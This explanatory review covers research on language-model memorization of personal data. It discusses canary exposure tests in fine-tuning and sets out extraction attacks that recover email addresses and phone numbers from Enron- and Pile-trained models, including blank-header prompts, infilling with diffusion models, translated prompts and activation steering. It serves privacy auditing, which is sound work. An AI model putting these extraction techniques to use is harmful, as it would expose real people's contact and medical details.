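| One fruit name per character | 1.73 |
| Each character in binary | 6.24 |
| Fruit names that also depended on the character before | 6.87 |
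| No code | 14.29 |

The instructions explained how to decode each version, so the first four inputs fully determined the answer. Exposure still rose well above chance when decoding was difficult. In all four vision-language models, the encoded codes scored between the visible and redacted ones. The easier it is to work out the secret from the input, the less the model memorizes it. The researchers call this factor "predictive context".

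### Telling copying, decoding and recall apart

A model that outputs 2893 may have read it in the input or remembered it from training. A tester can find out by keeping the rest of the email the same and changing only the code:

| Code in the test input | Output if the model copies | Output if the model recalls the code from the rest of the email |
|---|---|---|
| 2893, as in training | 2893 | 2893 |
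| Swapped for 5170 | 5170 | 2893 |
| Hidden | Something else | 2893 |

The first test alone can't show whether a model memorized the codes or learned to copy them. Further tests showed that both models had learned to copy. After training on visible codes, GPT-OSS-20B copied every original code and every swapped one, but recovered none when the researchers hid them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B copied 91.2% of the swapped codes and never output the original code instead.

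A test with encoded inputs needs another check, because the model might have learned to decode them or might only remember what each encoded string stood for. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on emails with binary codes, each appearing 64 times. Both models then recovered all 64 codes from their own binary versions. Given the binary version of another canary's code, they output that other code in 58 and 53 of 64 cases. But they converted none of 256 new binary numbers correctly. They copied 224 and 253 of the same numbers when shown them in ordinary digits, so they could write unfamiliar codes but hadn't learned to convert binary.

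The models learned a rough version of the conversion. They usually got the first digit of a new number right, but did little better than chance on the last.

A test that hides the code can miss this kind of memorization. In separate runs with 128 to 512 appearances, both models recovered all 64 codes when the binary version was present and none when it was removed. Suppose Dana's clinic replaces patient numbers with coded versions in the inputs but leaves the real numbers in the replies. Someone who knows Dana's coded number might be able to get the real one from the model, even though a test that hides the coded number finds nothing.

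### Dose and the ceiling

With redacted codes, more appearances raised exposure until it reached the maximum. GPT-OSS-20B had a median exposure of 3.95 after four appearances, 8.90 after eight and 13.29 after 16. The rise can be abrupt, and the number of appearances needed to trigger it can vary by model and task. For Qwen3-14B on TAT-QA, the median was 2.46 after 16 appearances but 13.29 after 32.

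Once a code ranks first, exposure can't rise any further, but exact recovery can still show whether the model continues to learn the code more firmly. After 16 appearances, Qwen2.5-VL-32B ranked the true code first in 199 of 216 measurements but produced it by greedy decoding in only 73. After 32 appearances, all four vision-language models ranked every code first and output at least 96% of them.

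The effect of a given number of copies also depends on the size of the training set. *Hubble* planted the same texts in training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. It reports that, with the same number of copies, models trained on the larger set memorized the texts less.

In real records, repetition may be a poor predictor of extraction. Szep and colleagues found that how often a name occurred in the discharge summaries explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they extracted it. They suspect that the surrounding text and the name's usefulness for the task matter more. Canary tests largely remove these differences by using the same format for every record, so the effect of repetition looks clearer than it may be in a hospital's files.

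### Early, late and spread out

For Qwen3-1.7B, the researchers inserted each canary eight times in either the first or the last fifth of training. The median exposure of the same canaries was 3.26 when they appeared early and 6.80 when they appeared late. Memorization of an early canary has more time to fade. Similarly, OLMo 2 forgot more of the documents that appeared early in mid-training.

That experiment used a constant learning rate. Many developers lower the rate during training, often along a cosine curve, and this can reverse the result. On Banking77, the medians after eight appearances were:

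| Placement | Constant learning rate | Cosine decay |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | 3.68 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

A learning rate that follows a cosine curve down to zero averages 97% of its starting value over the first fifth of training and 3% over the last fifth. The decaying rate here started at twice the constant rate, so early canaries got updates almost twice as large as under the constant rate, and late ones got updates about 15 times smaller. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also found that larger learning rates led to more memorization, even among models that fitted the training data equally well.

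The two Banking77 recipes started at different learning rates, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the decay. The screen task is a better comparison because both schedules had the same peak rate, although the constant schedule's updates were still larger in total. Each canary appeared twice. Appearing later in training raised exposure under the constant rate and lowered it under cosine decay, in all four models and every repetition. The decline under cosine decay remained when the researchers tested each group of canaries about 20 updates after its last appearance, so forgetting alone can't explain it.

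The spacing between a canary's two appearances also mattered. With cosine learning-rate decay, exposure in Qwen2.5-VL-7B was higher when the appearances were 125 updates apart than when they were 16 apart, even when the second came at about the same point in training. This may be because the wider gap put the first appearance earlier, when the learning rate was higher.

Timing also matters in pretraining. *Hubble* found that when texts were planted only in the first quarter of training, the final model hadn't memorized them. When they were planted only in the last quarter, it memorized more than when they were spread throughout. *Hubble* recommends putting sensitive data early in training. That advice is risky for fine-tuning, where the cosine results show that early placement can produce the highest exposure.

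### How other canaries change the result

To learn how many copies make a secret unsafe, a tester might plant canaries that appear different numbers of times in one training run. In GPT-OSS-20B, canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every canary in the run appeared four times, but 13.29 when the run also contained canaries that appeared 16, 32 and 64 times.

The mixed run had 1,856 canary examples, compared with 256, and correspondingly fewer ordinary ones, so the higher exposure could come from the other canaries, the missing ordinary examples or both. In the screen task, the researchers kept the original canaries in the same positions and added others that appeared more often, which again displaced ordinary examples. Median exposure for canaries that appeared once rose from 4.11 to 6.99 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B but fell slightly, from 2.43 to 2.03, in Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

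One experiment changed only the order of the training examples. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two groups of 64 canaries. The first group last appeared about 95% of the way through training, and the second group last appeared either shortly before or shortly after the first. When the second group finished before the first instead of after it, exposure was higher for 86% of the first group's canaries, with a median increase of 4.77. Both orders used the same training examples, so the number of canaries can't explain the difference.

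Perhaps the earlier canaries teach the model to link a name with a code, which makes the next link easier to learn. Seeing the format alone doesn't seem to be enough. In a single run where 512 different canaries, each appearing once, replaced the second group, the first group's median was 1.16, compared with 1.91 with no second group and 7.21 with the original second group placed first.

In membership tests, similar canaries tend to make one another harder to detect, and Dagréou and colleagues set out to reduce this interference. The two findings are compatible because exposure compares the possible codes within one canary, so a boost shared by all of them does not change the rank.

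The interaction may also be weaker between canaries that have little in common. *Hubble* planted book passages, biographies and test questions together in one model's training data, then trained three more models, each with texts for only one kind of risk. The combined model behaved like each single-risk model on the texts they shared. People's records in a real dataset can be much more alike than these three kinds of text.

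### What the researchers recommend

Schwarzschild and colleagues advise testers to run the test with the secret visible, hidden and swapped, keeping everything around it unchanged. They also recommend trying plausible changes in timing and in the other canaries, and reporting exposure separately from exact recovery. A report should include the learning-rate schedule, the number of updates, the position and spacing of the canaries, and the interval between their last appearance and the test.

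They caution against treating low exposure for visible codes as a privacy guarantee, and recommend other safeguards, such as software that removes personal data before training. Their results suggest that this software has to clean the replies as well as the inputs, because removing a number only from the input recreates the redacted condition, in which the models memorized most.

The study covers only fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how these effects combine with pretraining or reinforcement learning. Its secrets are short codes with a fixed format, and results may differ for facts about a person's life. The researchers also used a fixed set of prompts and decoding methods, so an attacker with better prompts might recover more codes. They compare canaries with one another and don't estimate the risk to real records.

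### One recipe, two verdicts

Suppose a bank fine-tunes GPT-OSS-20B on 10,003 customer messages and replies, with the constant learning rate from the Banking77 experiments. The bank will release the model only if the median canary's exposure is below 6.64, meaning the true code ranks outside the top 1% of candidates. It asks two auditors to test the training recipe.

The first auditor notices that customers usually quote their reference number and that the bank's reply repeats it, so she leaves the codes visible in her canaries' inputs. To make the test strict, she plants 64 canaries 64 times each, then hides the codes when she tests the model. If her results match the published ones, the median exposure is 1.18 and greedy decoding recovers no codes, so she approves the model.

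The second auditor notices that some replies contain a number the customer never gave, because an employee looked it up. He plants 64 canaries with redacted inputs, repeating each one 16 times. Their median exposure is 13.29, so at least half of his codes rank first among all 10,000 possible codes. He rejects the model, although he repeated each canary only a quarter as many times as the first auditor did.

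Both auditors measured correctly, using canaries that resemble some of the bank's data. The bank needs to find out how many of its replies contain a number that isn't in the customer's message. Even if only 50 do, the first audit didn't test the risk to those 50 customers. The second audit tested that kind of record, but with 16 copies of each canary. If each number appears in only one reply, the bank needs another run in which every canary appears only once, because more frequent canaries in the same data could raise the result.

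## What attacks recover of real personal data

Canary codes don't belong to real people, so some researchers instead test whether models reveal natural personal data, meaning details such as email addresses and phone numbers that were already in the training data. They can check their results only if they know what the training data contained, so most use small open models trained on the Pile, which includes the Enron emails.

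In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023), Nils Lukas and other researchers tested attackers who collect personal data in bulk and attackers who start from redacted documents. Larger models leaked more, and information repeated in the training data leaked more often. Attackers in later experiments differ just as much in what they start with, which explains much of the variation in the results.

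### Text that only looks like personal data

A model that continues "please send an email to" will almost always write something formatted like an email address, whether or not the address exists. Makhlouf and colleagues gave 5,000 such prompts to GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open model trained on the Pile. On average, it wrote 1,632 different strings formatted like email addresses, but only 27 of them occurred in the Enron emails in its training data. It also wrote 939 strings formatted like phone numbers, 15 of which occurred in those emails. An earlier study with the same model and prompts had reported 245 addresses without separating real ones from invented ones.

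Blank email headers, with lines such as "From:", "To:" and "Subject:" left empty, worked much better, although they contain no information about anyone. Given these prompts, GPT-J-6B, a larger model trained on the same data, produced an average of 374 different real Enron addresses per 5,000 prompts, compared with 413 when given the first twelve words of real training emails. The real text helped more with phone numbers, yielding 180 compared with 76 for blank headers. Blank headers probably work because they resemble the start of the emails in the training data.

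The 374 addresses made up 7.5% of the address-like strings that GPT-J generated, so someone collecting addresses in bulk would get about 12 other strings for every verified address. Some of those other strings could also be real addresses, because Makhlouf and colleagues checked only against the Enron emails and not the rest of the Pile.

Repetition in the training data made addresses much easier to recover. Across 315,000 outputs from seven models, the researchers recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occur once (0.2%) and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occur at least 50 times (27%). The rate stayed below 1% for addresses with up to 13 occurrences, then climbed steeply.

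A match with the training data doesn't prove memorization. Many Enron addresses consist of a first name, a period and a last name, so a model can produce a real one by following the pattern. Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge this but count such matches as leaks, since the model reveals a real person's details either way.

Lucky guesses may matter for phone numbers too. The recovery rate was about 1.5% whether a number occurred once or five times, though memorization should increase with repetition. Numbers at one company often share their first six digits. Once a model has learned those six, only 10,000 endings are possible, and many will belong to someone.

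### Addresses that come out in any context

Some addresses, such as the support address of a popular software project, are so common that a model writes them after almost any prompt. If a model writes one after a particular document's text, that doesn't show that it memorized the document. In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) therefore tested each address and phone number twice, once after the text that preceded it in training and once after unrelated text. An identifier counted as leaked only if the model reproduced it exactly in the first test and not in the second.

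Maricato took 500 documents from the Pile, 300 with an email address and 200 with a phone number, and sampled 32 continuations for each. Pythia-6.9B leaked 64 email addresses (21.3%) and 19 phone numbers (9.5%), for a total of 83 documents (16.6%). Without the check on unrelated text, the email count would have been 80.

The leakage rate rose from 5.6% for the 410-million-parameter Pythia to 16.6% for the largest model tested. The share of identifiers that the models produced after unrelated text stayed at about 6%, so the larger models were not simply producing common addresses more often. Leakage was about three times as high in code, markup and configuration files (35.8%) as in prose (12.1%), and code is the most heavily duplicated content in the Pile.

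Removing near-duplicate documents before training made no measurable difference. Pythia-2.8B leaked 12.8% of the identifiers and the version trained on deduplicated data leaked 14.0%, a gap well within what chance could produce. But the test was too small to detect an improvement of a few percentage points. The deduplicated model was also trained for about one and a half passes over its smaller dataset, which may have offset some of the benefit.

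Maricato's check can count a guess as a leak. Suppose a web page introduces Dana Whitlock of Northgate Books and gives the shop's web address. A model could guess that her email address is her first and last name at the shop's domain. It wouldn't write that address after unrelated text, so the check would count the address as a leak even if the model had never trained on it.

Maricato argues that a model can't by chance reproduce an identifier from a document it hasn't seen. This is nearly true of a phone number with no similar number nearby, but not of an email address built from a name. Running the same test on addresses from the held-out part of the Pile would have shown how many a model can guess.

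Maricato did make that kind of comparison for ordinary text, using Pythia-2.8B. For code, the best continuation recovered on average 71% of the five-word sequences in training documents and 27% in held-out ones. For Wikipedia, the two groups differed by about one percentage point. A model that can complete training text may therefore complete new text of the same kind just as well, which makes the missing comparison for addresses more important.

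### How much a name gives away

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined guessable addresses. The study tested three multilingual mGPT models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on web pages in 32 languages from their training data. Each prompt contained the 100 tokens before an email address or phone number, and the model had one attempt, using greedy decoding.

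The researchers measured how much of the answer was already in the prompt:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{longest run of characters found in both prompt and answer}}{\text{length of the answer}}$$

For email addresses, the overlap is the average of the scores for the parts before and after the @ sign, weighted by length. Dana's address at the shop would have an overlap of 1, because the page gives both her full name and the domain. If a page lists a ten-digit fax number and the phone number differs only in its last digit, the overlap is 0.9.

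The 13-billion-parameter model correctly completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The average overlap was 0.90 for the addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or a neighboring extension. The model got almost nothing right when the overlap was below 0.5. The few exceptions included an English phone number with an overlap of 0.20.

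The same model also produced some correct email addresses from names alone. Across six prompt templates, some of which also gave a phone number, it produced 172 correct addresses, including 143 from Gmail. Most of these closely followed the person's name.

The strongest evidence comes from 16,826 examples that the models had not trained on. At the same level of overlap, the models completed email addresses from these examples about as often as addresses from their training data, so training on a page had apparently done little to help them complete the address on it.

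Luo and colleagues conclude that hints in the prompt explain previously reported leaks better than memorization does. Their evidence is good for the mGPT models, which leaked little, but weaker for other models. They also tested GPT-J-6B on the Enron emails, where it completed 333 addresses, or just under 1%. The average overlap with the prompt was again higher for correct answers (0.77) than for wrong ones (0.55), but this doesn't rule out memorization. Most work addresses contain the owner's name, so a memorized address will usually overlap with the prompt too. Only a comparison with unseen addresses can separate the two explanations.

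The blank headers contained no names, which also makes it hard to claim that hints explain the leaks in general. GPT-J may have written an employee's name first and then worked out the address from it, but it still had to produce the names of hundreds of real employees. When Luo and colleagues simply asked the largest mGPT model to list email addresses and phone numbers, less than 0.3% of its answers were real, but that still amounted to 140 addresses and 2,074 phone numbers. The researchers don't estimate how many phone numbers would match by chance, which could be a large share because the model generated so many.

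### What translation reveals about guessing

In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that memorized a detail in English would reveal it in another language. They prompted seven models with the 200 tokens before a phone number, email address or Twitter handle in English web pages from the Pile, then repeated the attack with faithful translations. Web searches for a sample of the translations found no copies online, so the models are unlikely to have trained on them.

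| Detail | Tested | GPT-J-6B, English | GPT-J-6B, French | Llama 3.2 3B, English | Llama 3.2 3B, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers | 3,000 | 495 | 18 | 388 | 111 |
| Email addresses | 4,695 | 726 | 121 | 329 | 195 |
| Twitter handles | 9,005 | 1,020 | 426 | 548 | 492 |

GPT-J recovered 495 phone numbers in English but only 18 of them in French translation. A faithful translation changes the wording but should keep hints such as names, web addresses and fax numbers, so if GPT-J had inferred the phone numbers from these hints, it should have recovered most of them again. Memorization of the exact English text therefore probably explains many of the others, although GPT-J's limited French must account for part of the drop.

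Rewording the prompts in English avoids the language problem. This cut leaks of email addresses and Twitter handles to between a quarter and a third of the original number. But the paraphrases also changed the order in which people and organizations appeared, which could have made the hints less useful.

Nazare and colleagues argue that some leaks survived translation because multilingual models represent the same content similarly in different languages. They found that the models' internal activations for a prompt and its translation were similar, especially in the middle layers. Guessing could also explain much of the pattern. Twitter handles, which often repeat the name of a person or website, survived translation best, and phone numbers survived worst. The researchers did not test details that the models had never seen, which would have helped distinguish between the two explanations.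 Nobody has publicly confirmed that the Llama and Qwen models were trained on these pages.

The results matter for anyone who tests a safeguard only in English, because an attacker with a French version of a page may be able to recover some of the same details.

### Restoring redacted details

An attacker trying to restore details removed from a document has the text before and after each gap. An ordinary language model generates text from left to right, but a diffusion language model suits this attack because it starts with gaps and fills them over several steps, using the words on both sides.

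Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, fine-tuned two such models on 10,000 Enron messages, with five passes over the data. They then masked only the email addresses or phone numbers and asked each model to fill them in:

| Model | Email addresses, before fine-tuning | Email addresses, after | Phone numbers, before | Phone numbers, after |
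|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 1.4% | 40.5% | 0.3% | 28.9% |
| Dream-7B | 2.1% | 10.8% | 0.1% | 35.8% |

The results before fine-tuning are a baseline for guessing. This baseline is probably too low for email addresses, because fine-tuning also teaches a model how Enron forms its addresses. A model fine-tuned on other Enron messages would be a fairer comparison. The phone number results are more convincing, because a model that has learned the company's usual first six digits must still produce the last four.

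Near misses can also help an attacker. LLaDA got 41.3% of the phone numbers right to within two tokens, which may leave few enough possibilities to try them all.

Given only the text before the gap, LLaDA recovered 16.3% of the email addresses, while LLaMA-2-7B, a left-to-right model fine-tuned on the same data, recovered 35.9%. An attacker can also use the text after the gap against a left-to-right model. In a method introduced by Lukas and colleagues, the attacker samples several candidates, adds the text that follows the gap, and keeps the candidate that makes the whole passage most probable. This raised LLaMA-2-7B's rate to 49.9%.

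After instruction tuning on other data to make it an assistant, LLaDA reproduced fewer of the email addresses it had memorized, but about as many phone numbers as before. In a separate test, Wang and Asokan fine-tuned LLaDA on pairs of requests and replies, then gave it only the replies. It reproduced 3.4% of the requests word for word. A user's request to a chatbot can contain far more sensitive information than an email address.

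Diffusion models look safer than left-to-right models if the attacker has only the text before a personal detail. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one model of each kind, both with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same data, then trained both on the Enron emails for one pass. They tested 3,000 email addresses, after removing prompts that contained any other address. With 10,000 attempts per address, the left-to-right model had at least a 50% chance of producing each of 213 addresses, compared with 16 for the diffusion model. Of 3,000 phone numbers, the left-to-right model had the same chance of producing each of 5, and the diffusion model none.

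The researchers tried to confirm that the diffusion model had memorized training text by comparing how well it predicted Enron text and spam emails from 2007. It predicted the Enron text better, but training on Enron emails makes a model better at predicting even unseen emails in that style, so unseen Enron emails would have been a better baseline.

In Szep and colleagues' hospital experiment, too, the models could complete some of the names before fine-tuning, so the private records didn't explain all of their later completions.

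### Why the rates differ so much

The experiments use different models, data and numbers of attempts, so their rates can't be used to rank models by safety. The table lists each experiment's main result.

| Experiment | Model and data | What the attacker starts with | Check against false leaks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makhlouf and colleagues | GPT-J-6B, Enron emails in pretraining | A blank email header | Match with the training data | 374 addresses per 5,000 prompts, 0.4% of those in the data |
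| Maricato | Pythia-6.9B, the Pile | The text before the detail, 32 attempts | Unrelated text as a prompt | 16.6% of addresses and phone numbers |
| Luo, Chen and colleagues | mGPT 13B, web pages in 32 languages | The text before the detail, one attempt | Overlap with the prompt, unseen addresses | 1.08% of addresses, mostly guessable |
| Nazare and colleagues | GPT-J-6B, web pages in the Pile | The text before the detail, one attempt | None for guessable details | 15.5% of addresses, 16.5% of phone numbers |
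| Luo, Yu and colleagues | 1.1-billion-parameter left-to-right model, fine-tuned on Enron | The text before the detail, 10,000 attempts | No other address in the prompt | 7.1% of addresses |
| Wang and Asokan | LLaDA-8B, fine-tuned on Enron | All the text around the detail | Same model before fine-tuning | 40.5% of addresses, 28.9% of phone numbers |

No experiment in the table tests a large, leaky model on unseen addresses from the same source. Such a test would extend the earlier matched comparison from Wikipedia passages to personal details. Until someone runs it, phone numbers are better evidence than email addresses, if the prompt contains no similar number. Maricato's 9.5% and the 16.5% from GPT-J suggest that models of this size memorize a substantial minority of phone numbers in web text, which an attacker can recover if they already have the words that precede each number.

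### When one person's data affect another's

A person's risk also depends on whose data are in the training set with theirs. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025), Jaydeep Borkar and colleagues tracked how leakage changed as personal data entered and left the training data. Adding some people's data increased memorization of other people's by up to about 7.5 times. Seeing similar-looking details later in training could also make a model start to reveal details it had seen earlier but had not been reproducing. This effect accounted for up to a third of the memorization in the experiments.

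When the researchers removed some people's details and retrained the model, the new model memorized details of other people that the old one had not revealed. If Dana asks the clinic to delete her letter and the clinic retrains its model, another patient's phone number could become extractable. The clinic would have to test the new model, including for patients whose records hadn't changed.

Average rates also hide large differences between people. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Moritz Knolle and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examined membership inference against medical classifiers, which assign labels to records instead of generating text. According to Maricato's summary, an attack could have an AUC near chance overall and still reliably identify a small group of patients. This group grew with model capacity, and some patients remained vulnerable to an attacker who had only part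 of their record.

Maricato found a similar contrast in language models. A classifier given sampled text as well as the documents detected membership barely better than one given the documents alone, yet the Pythia models reproduced dozens of individual identifiers. A developer who reported only the AUC would miss the people those identifiers belong to, although each of them counts under the European Data Protection Board's test of anonymity.

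### Contact details and older models

Nearly all of this evidence concerns contact details, many of which their owners had published or included in email signatures. The credit card and social security numbers in *The Secret Sharer* are a rare exception. The evidence shows little about how often models reveal diagnoses or bank balances, which have no standard format and are harder to search for automatically.

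The recovered details were also already public. Anyone can download the Enron emails, and Maricato notes that every recovered identifier is available in the published training data. The attacks therefore added little to the risk for the people concerned. The same recovery rates would be much more serious for a model trained on private records.

The Enron emails are also an unusual source because they come from one company, most addresses follow a pattern, and long chains of quoted replies repeat the same signatures many times. Makhlouf and colleagues chose them because they knew of no other public collection that is both rich in real personal data and part of a known training set.

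Most of the models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and several date from 2023 or earlier. Leakage rose with size in the Pythia and GPT-Neo families. But developers of newer models may filter out more personal data before training, and commercial chatbots can refuse requests or block outputs, so it is unclear whether a current commercial model would leak more or less. Its developer could run the same tests, but outsiders who don't know the training data can't verify most of the extracted text.

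Attack methods also continue to improve. An attacker who has a model's weights can change its internal activations while it generates text. In *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026) combined this method with an existing attack on Llama 3 8B, which raised the number of names recovered from the Enron emails from 38,411 to 51,810, although a model can easily produce common names by chance.

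## Can canary results be carried over to real personal records?

A developer that trains a model on confidential records often has only the result of a canary test, which uses planted data, and has to work out what it implies for the people whose real records are in the training set.

Canary results can be carried over to real records in two ways. One way is to treat the canaries as a sample. If 2% of them leaked, about 2% of similar records will leak. This gives a rate, but the canaries have to resemble the records closely. The other way is to treat the canaries as a worst case. If the tester made them as easy to memorize as possible and they still didn't leak, ordinary records won't either. Here the canaries can differ from the records, provided that each difference makes the canaries easier to extract, but the result is only an upper limit on leakage.

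| Premise | Sample: "records like these leak at this rate" | Worst case: "no record leaks more than these" |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | Real attackers know about as much as the tester assumed | Real attackers know no more than the tester assumed |
| Retention | The model stores real records about as well as canaries | The model stores no real record better than the canaries |
| Repetition and timing | Real records appear about as often, at similar points in training | No real record appears more often or at a riskier point |
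| Detection | The tester's attack finds nearly everything a real attacker could | The tester's attack finds nearly everything a real attacker could |

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion covers only leaks from training data. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) sorts the ways language models expose personal data into five types, and reproducing training data is only one of them.

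### What the attacker already knows

Testers usually have token probabilities, the exact text before the secret and a full list of candidates. Few real attackers have all three. This supports treating canary results as a worst case, and it means that a rate measured on a sample tends to overstate the risk from real attackers.

*Hubble* shows how much an attack's accuracy depends on what the attacker already knows. The researchers invented biographies, each with nine details such as a birthplace, a university and an email address, and randomly assigned each one to appear between 0 and 256 times in the pretraining data. They then tried to recover individual details, starting with anything from the rest of the biography to only the person's name. For biographies that appeared just 16 times, attacks on an 8-billion-parameter model were close to 100% accurate when they used the rest of the biography,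 but much less accurate when they used only the name.

A test that supplies the original text may therefore overstate the risk from someone who has only a name. But canaries planted as exact copies can understate the risk to a fact that many pages report in different words. The researchers also trained models on reworded versions of each biography instead of exact copies. When there were many versions, name-only attacks succeeded more often on the larger of these models than on the model trained on exact copies.

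### Completing a text and answering a question

Suppose the training data repeat a single line: "Dana Whitlock, Northgate Books, open Tuesday to Saturday, 555-0142." A model can learn to predict the number from the opening hours just before it, while linking the number only weakly to Dana's name. It would then complete the line perfectly but might fail when a user asks for Dana's number. If forty pages gave the number in forty different wordings, her name would be one of the few things they had in common, so the model would be more likely to learn to link the number to her name.

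*Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy* (Sander, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026) studied this difference by fine-tuning models on invented biographies, training them to follow instructions and then trying to extract the details through chat. Better word-for-word memorization did not necessarily lead to more leakage. Models that were better at processing what they had learned leaked more through chat, even when they were smaller. Some kinds of detail were easier to extract than others.

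A test can also miss a leak if it tries to link a person to their data in only one direction. *Hubble* includes planted conversations in which people reveal their interests under random usernames. Given a username, the models did barely better than chance at choosing that person's description from ten. When given the description instead, the best attack picked the right username 34% of the time for chats with 64 copies, compared with 10% for guessing.

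A canary test can prompt a model both with a record's own text and with a question about the record. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, planted made-up drug names, such as "Mabsartinib", in the records of invented patients. One test gives the model the record up to the drug name. The other asks which medication starting with "M" the patient was prescribed. Both measure the probability the model assigns to the tokens of the planted name. For Qwen3.5-4B, the two tests' results were strongly correlated (0.84). However, neither test measures how often a chatbot would give the drug name in a reply.

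### How well models retain different records

A random code is a reasonable stand-in for a card number or a randomly generated password, because a model can predict any of them only by memorizing it. The real card and social security numbers in *The Secret Sharer* had high exposure, like the planted ones.

The comparison is weaker for other kinds of text. In the 8-billion-parameter *Hubble* model trained on 500 billion tokens, the loss score barely separated planted from unplanted texts when each planted text appeared once, with an AUC of 0.54 for both biographies and passages from little-known books. At 16 copies, the AUC was 0.90 for biographies and 0.73 for book passages. Memorization also differed among occupations, email addresses and random identifiers, and a model could memorize one detail of a biography but not another. A rate for one type of secret therefore doesn't apply to a whole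 record.

Luo and colleagues showed that hints in the prompt can make a guess look like a leak. But a guessable value also needs less memorization to be extracted. Suppose training makes the correct value eight times as likely relative to each alternative. The probability of a four-digit canary would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 8 in 10,000, and a tester who sampled a few replies per canary would almost certainly never see it. If the secret were one of ten equally likely diagnoses, the same change would raise its probability from 10% to 47%, compared with 6% for each of the others. An attacker would learn a lot about the patient from memorization too weak for the canary test to detect.

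Mitchell and colleagues' study gives the worst-case argument some support, since most of its specially designed canaries leaked more than real emails through synthetic data. But the best design changed with the adapter's capacity and the attack. A tester can show that some canaries leak more than a set of real records in one set-up, but can't conclude that no record in the data would leak more than those canaries. *Unmasking the Secret Code* lists a direct comparison of optimized canaries, more realistic canaries and natural records as an open question.

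### Near-copies and people with many records

A developer can count how often its real records occur and plant canaries with the same numbers of copies. In fine-tuning, it can also match the canaries' positions in the training order to those of the records. This is good support for applying canary results to real records if the developer can recognize every copy of a record.

Real information often recurs with small changes. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much these near-copies add to memorization. They planted 100-token canaries alongside altered versions, continued training four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and ran a membership attack on the originals. They then worked out how many exact copies would have made the attack equally successful. For example, if nine near-copies had the same effect as six exact copies,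 each near-copy would count as about 0.67 of an exact one.

| Change to the 100-token canary | Value of one near-copy, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted after every 20 | 0.70 |
| Paraphrased by another language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

The last three rows are for one model, GPT-Neo 1.3B. Paraphrases that shared more wording with the original had more effect, so Shilov and colleagues conclude that the models mostly memorized overlapping tokens rather than meaning. This is compatible with the success of name-only attacks on the paraphrase-trained *Hubble* models, because those attacks tested memory for a fact that every version contained, while Shilov and colleagues tested memory for a particular wording.

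Passages that are heavily repeated in real data can also have many near-copies. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a web dataset of 627 billion tokens whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. They picked 100 passages that each had about 1,000 exact copies. On average, each passage also had about 4,000 near-copies that differed by at most 14 token edits. Deleting exact repeats of 50 tokens or more, a common cleaning step, would still leave about 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits. These figures are estimates from a scan of 5% of the data. The researchers deliberately chose heavily repeated passages and expect a random passage to have few near-copies.

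Less extreme repetition is also easy to undercount. An earlier paper, *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), looked at passages with exact duplicates in the Pile and found that almost 30% of them also had at least one near-copy with at most four tokens changed.

A near-copy makes a secret easier to extract only if it contains the secret. One group of near-copies in SlimPajama was Wikipedia articles about French towns, which share a template but have different names and facts. Training on a thousand of these articles teaches a model the template and may help it guess typical values, but the articles don't repeat the facts about any one town. Forty pages with Dana's number do repeat her secret, even if they share little other wording.

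A patient may also have dozens of records. Some repeat the same phone number, so the model trains on it more often, while others add new secrets that could leak. If each of 30 records has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is about 3%. Tests that use canaries for invented patients with one record each would miss this accumulated risk. They would also miss how similar patients' records can make one another more or less likely to be memorized.

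Matching the number of copies may still not be enough, because repetition poorly predicted how often Szep and colleagues could extract a name from the hospital summaries.

### What the attack misses

Finding canary exposures at chance level is much better evidence than merely failing to make the model produce the codes.

But most real personal information has no complete list of alternatives to rank it against, so testers often look for the text itself in the model's output. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, estimate that extraction tests based on greedy decoding leave around 90% of partly memorized training text unexamined.

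Results also depend on how the tester scores the output. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that stops a model from outputting any exact copy of its training text. A test that counted only exact copies would find no leaks, but the researchers could extract memorized information by slightly changing the style of the prompt, and sometimes with the original prompt.

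This premise is hard to defend because a tester can't measure what every possible attack would find. Cooper and colleagues argue that a negative result under one extraction procedure is no evidence of what another would find. That is a little too strong if the procedures are similar, but a failed greedy search doesn't rule out that sampling thousands of outputs would succeed.

### What zero leaks can rule out

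Suppose the clinic plants 3,000 canaries and none leak. If each had an independent probability $p$ of leaking, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{3000}$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.1\%$$

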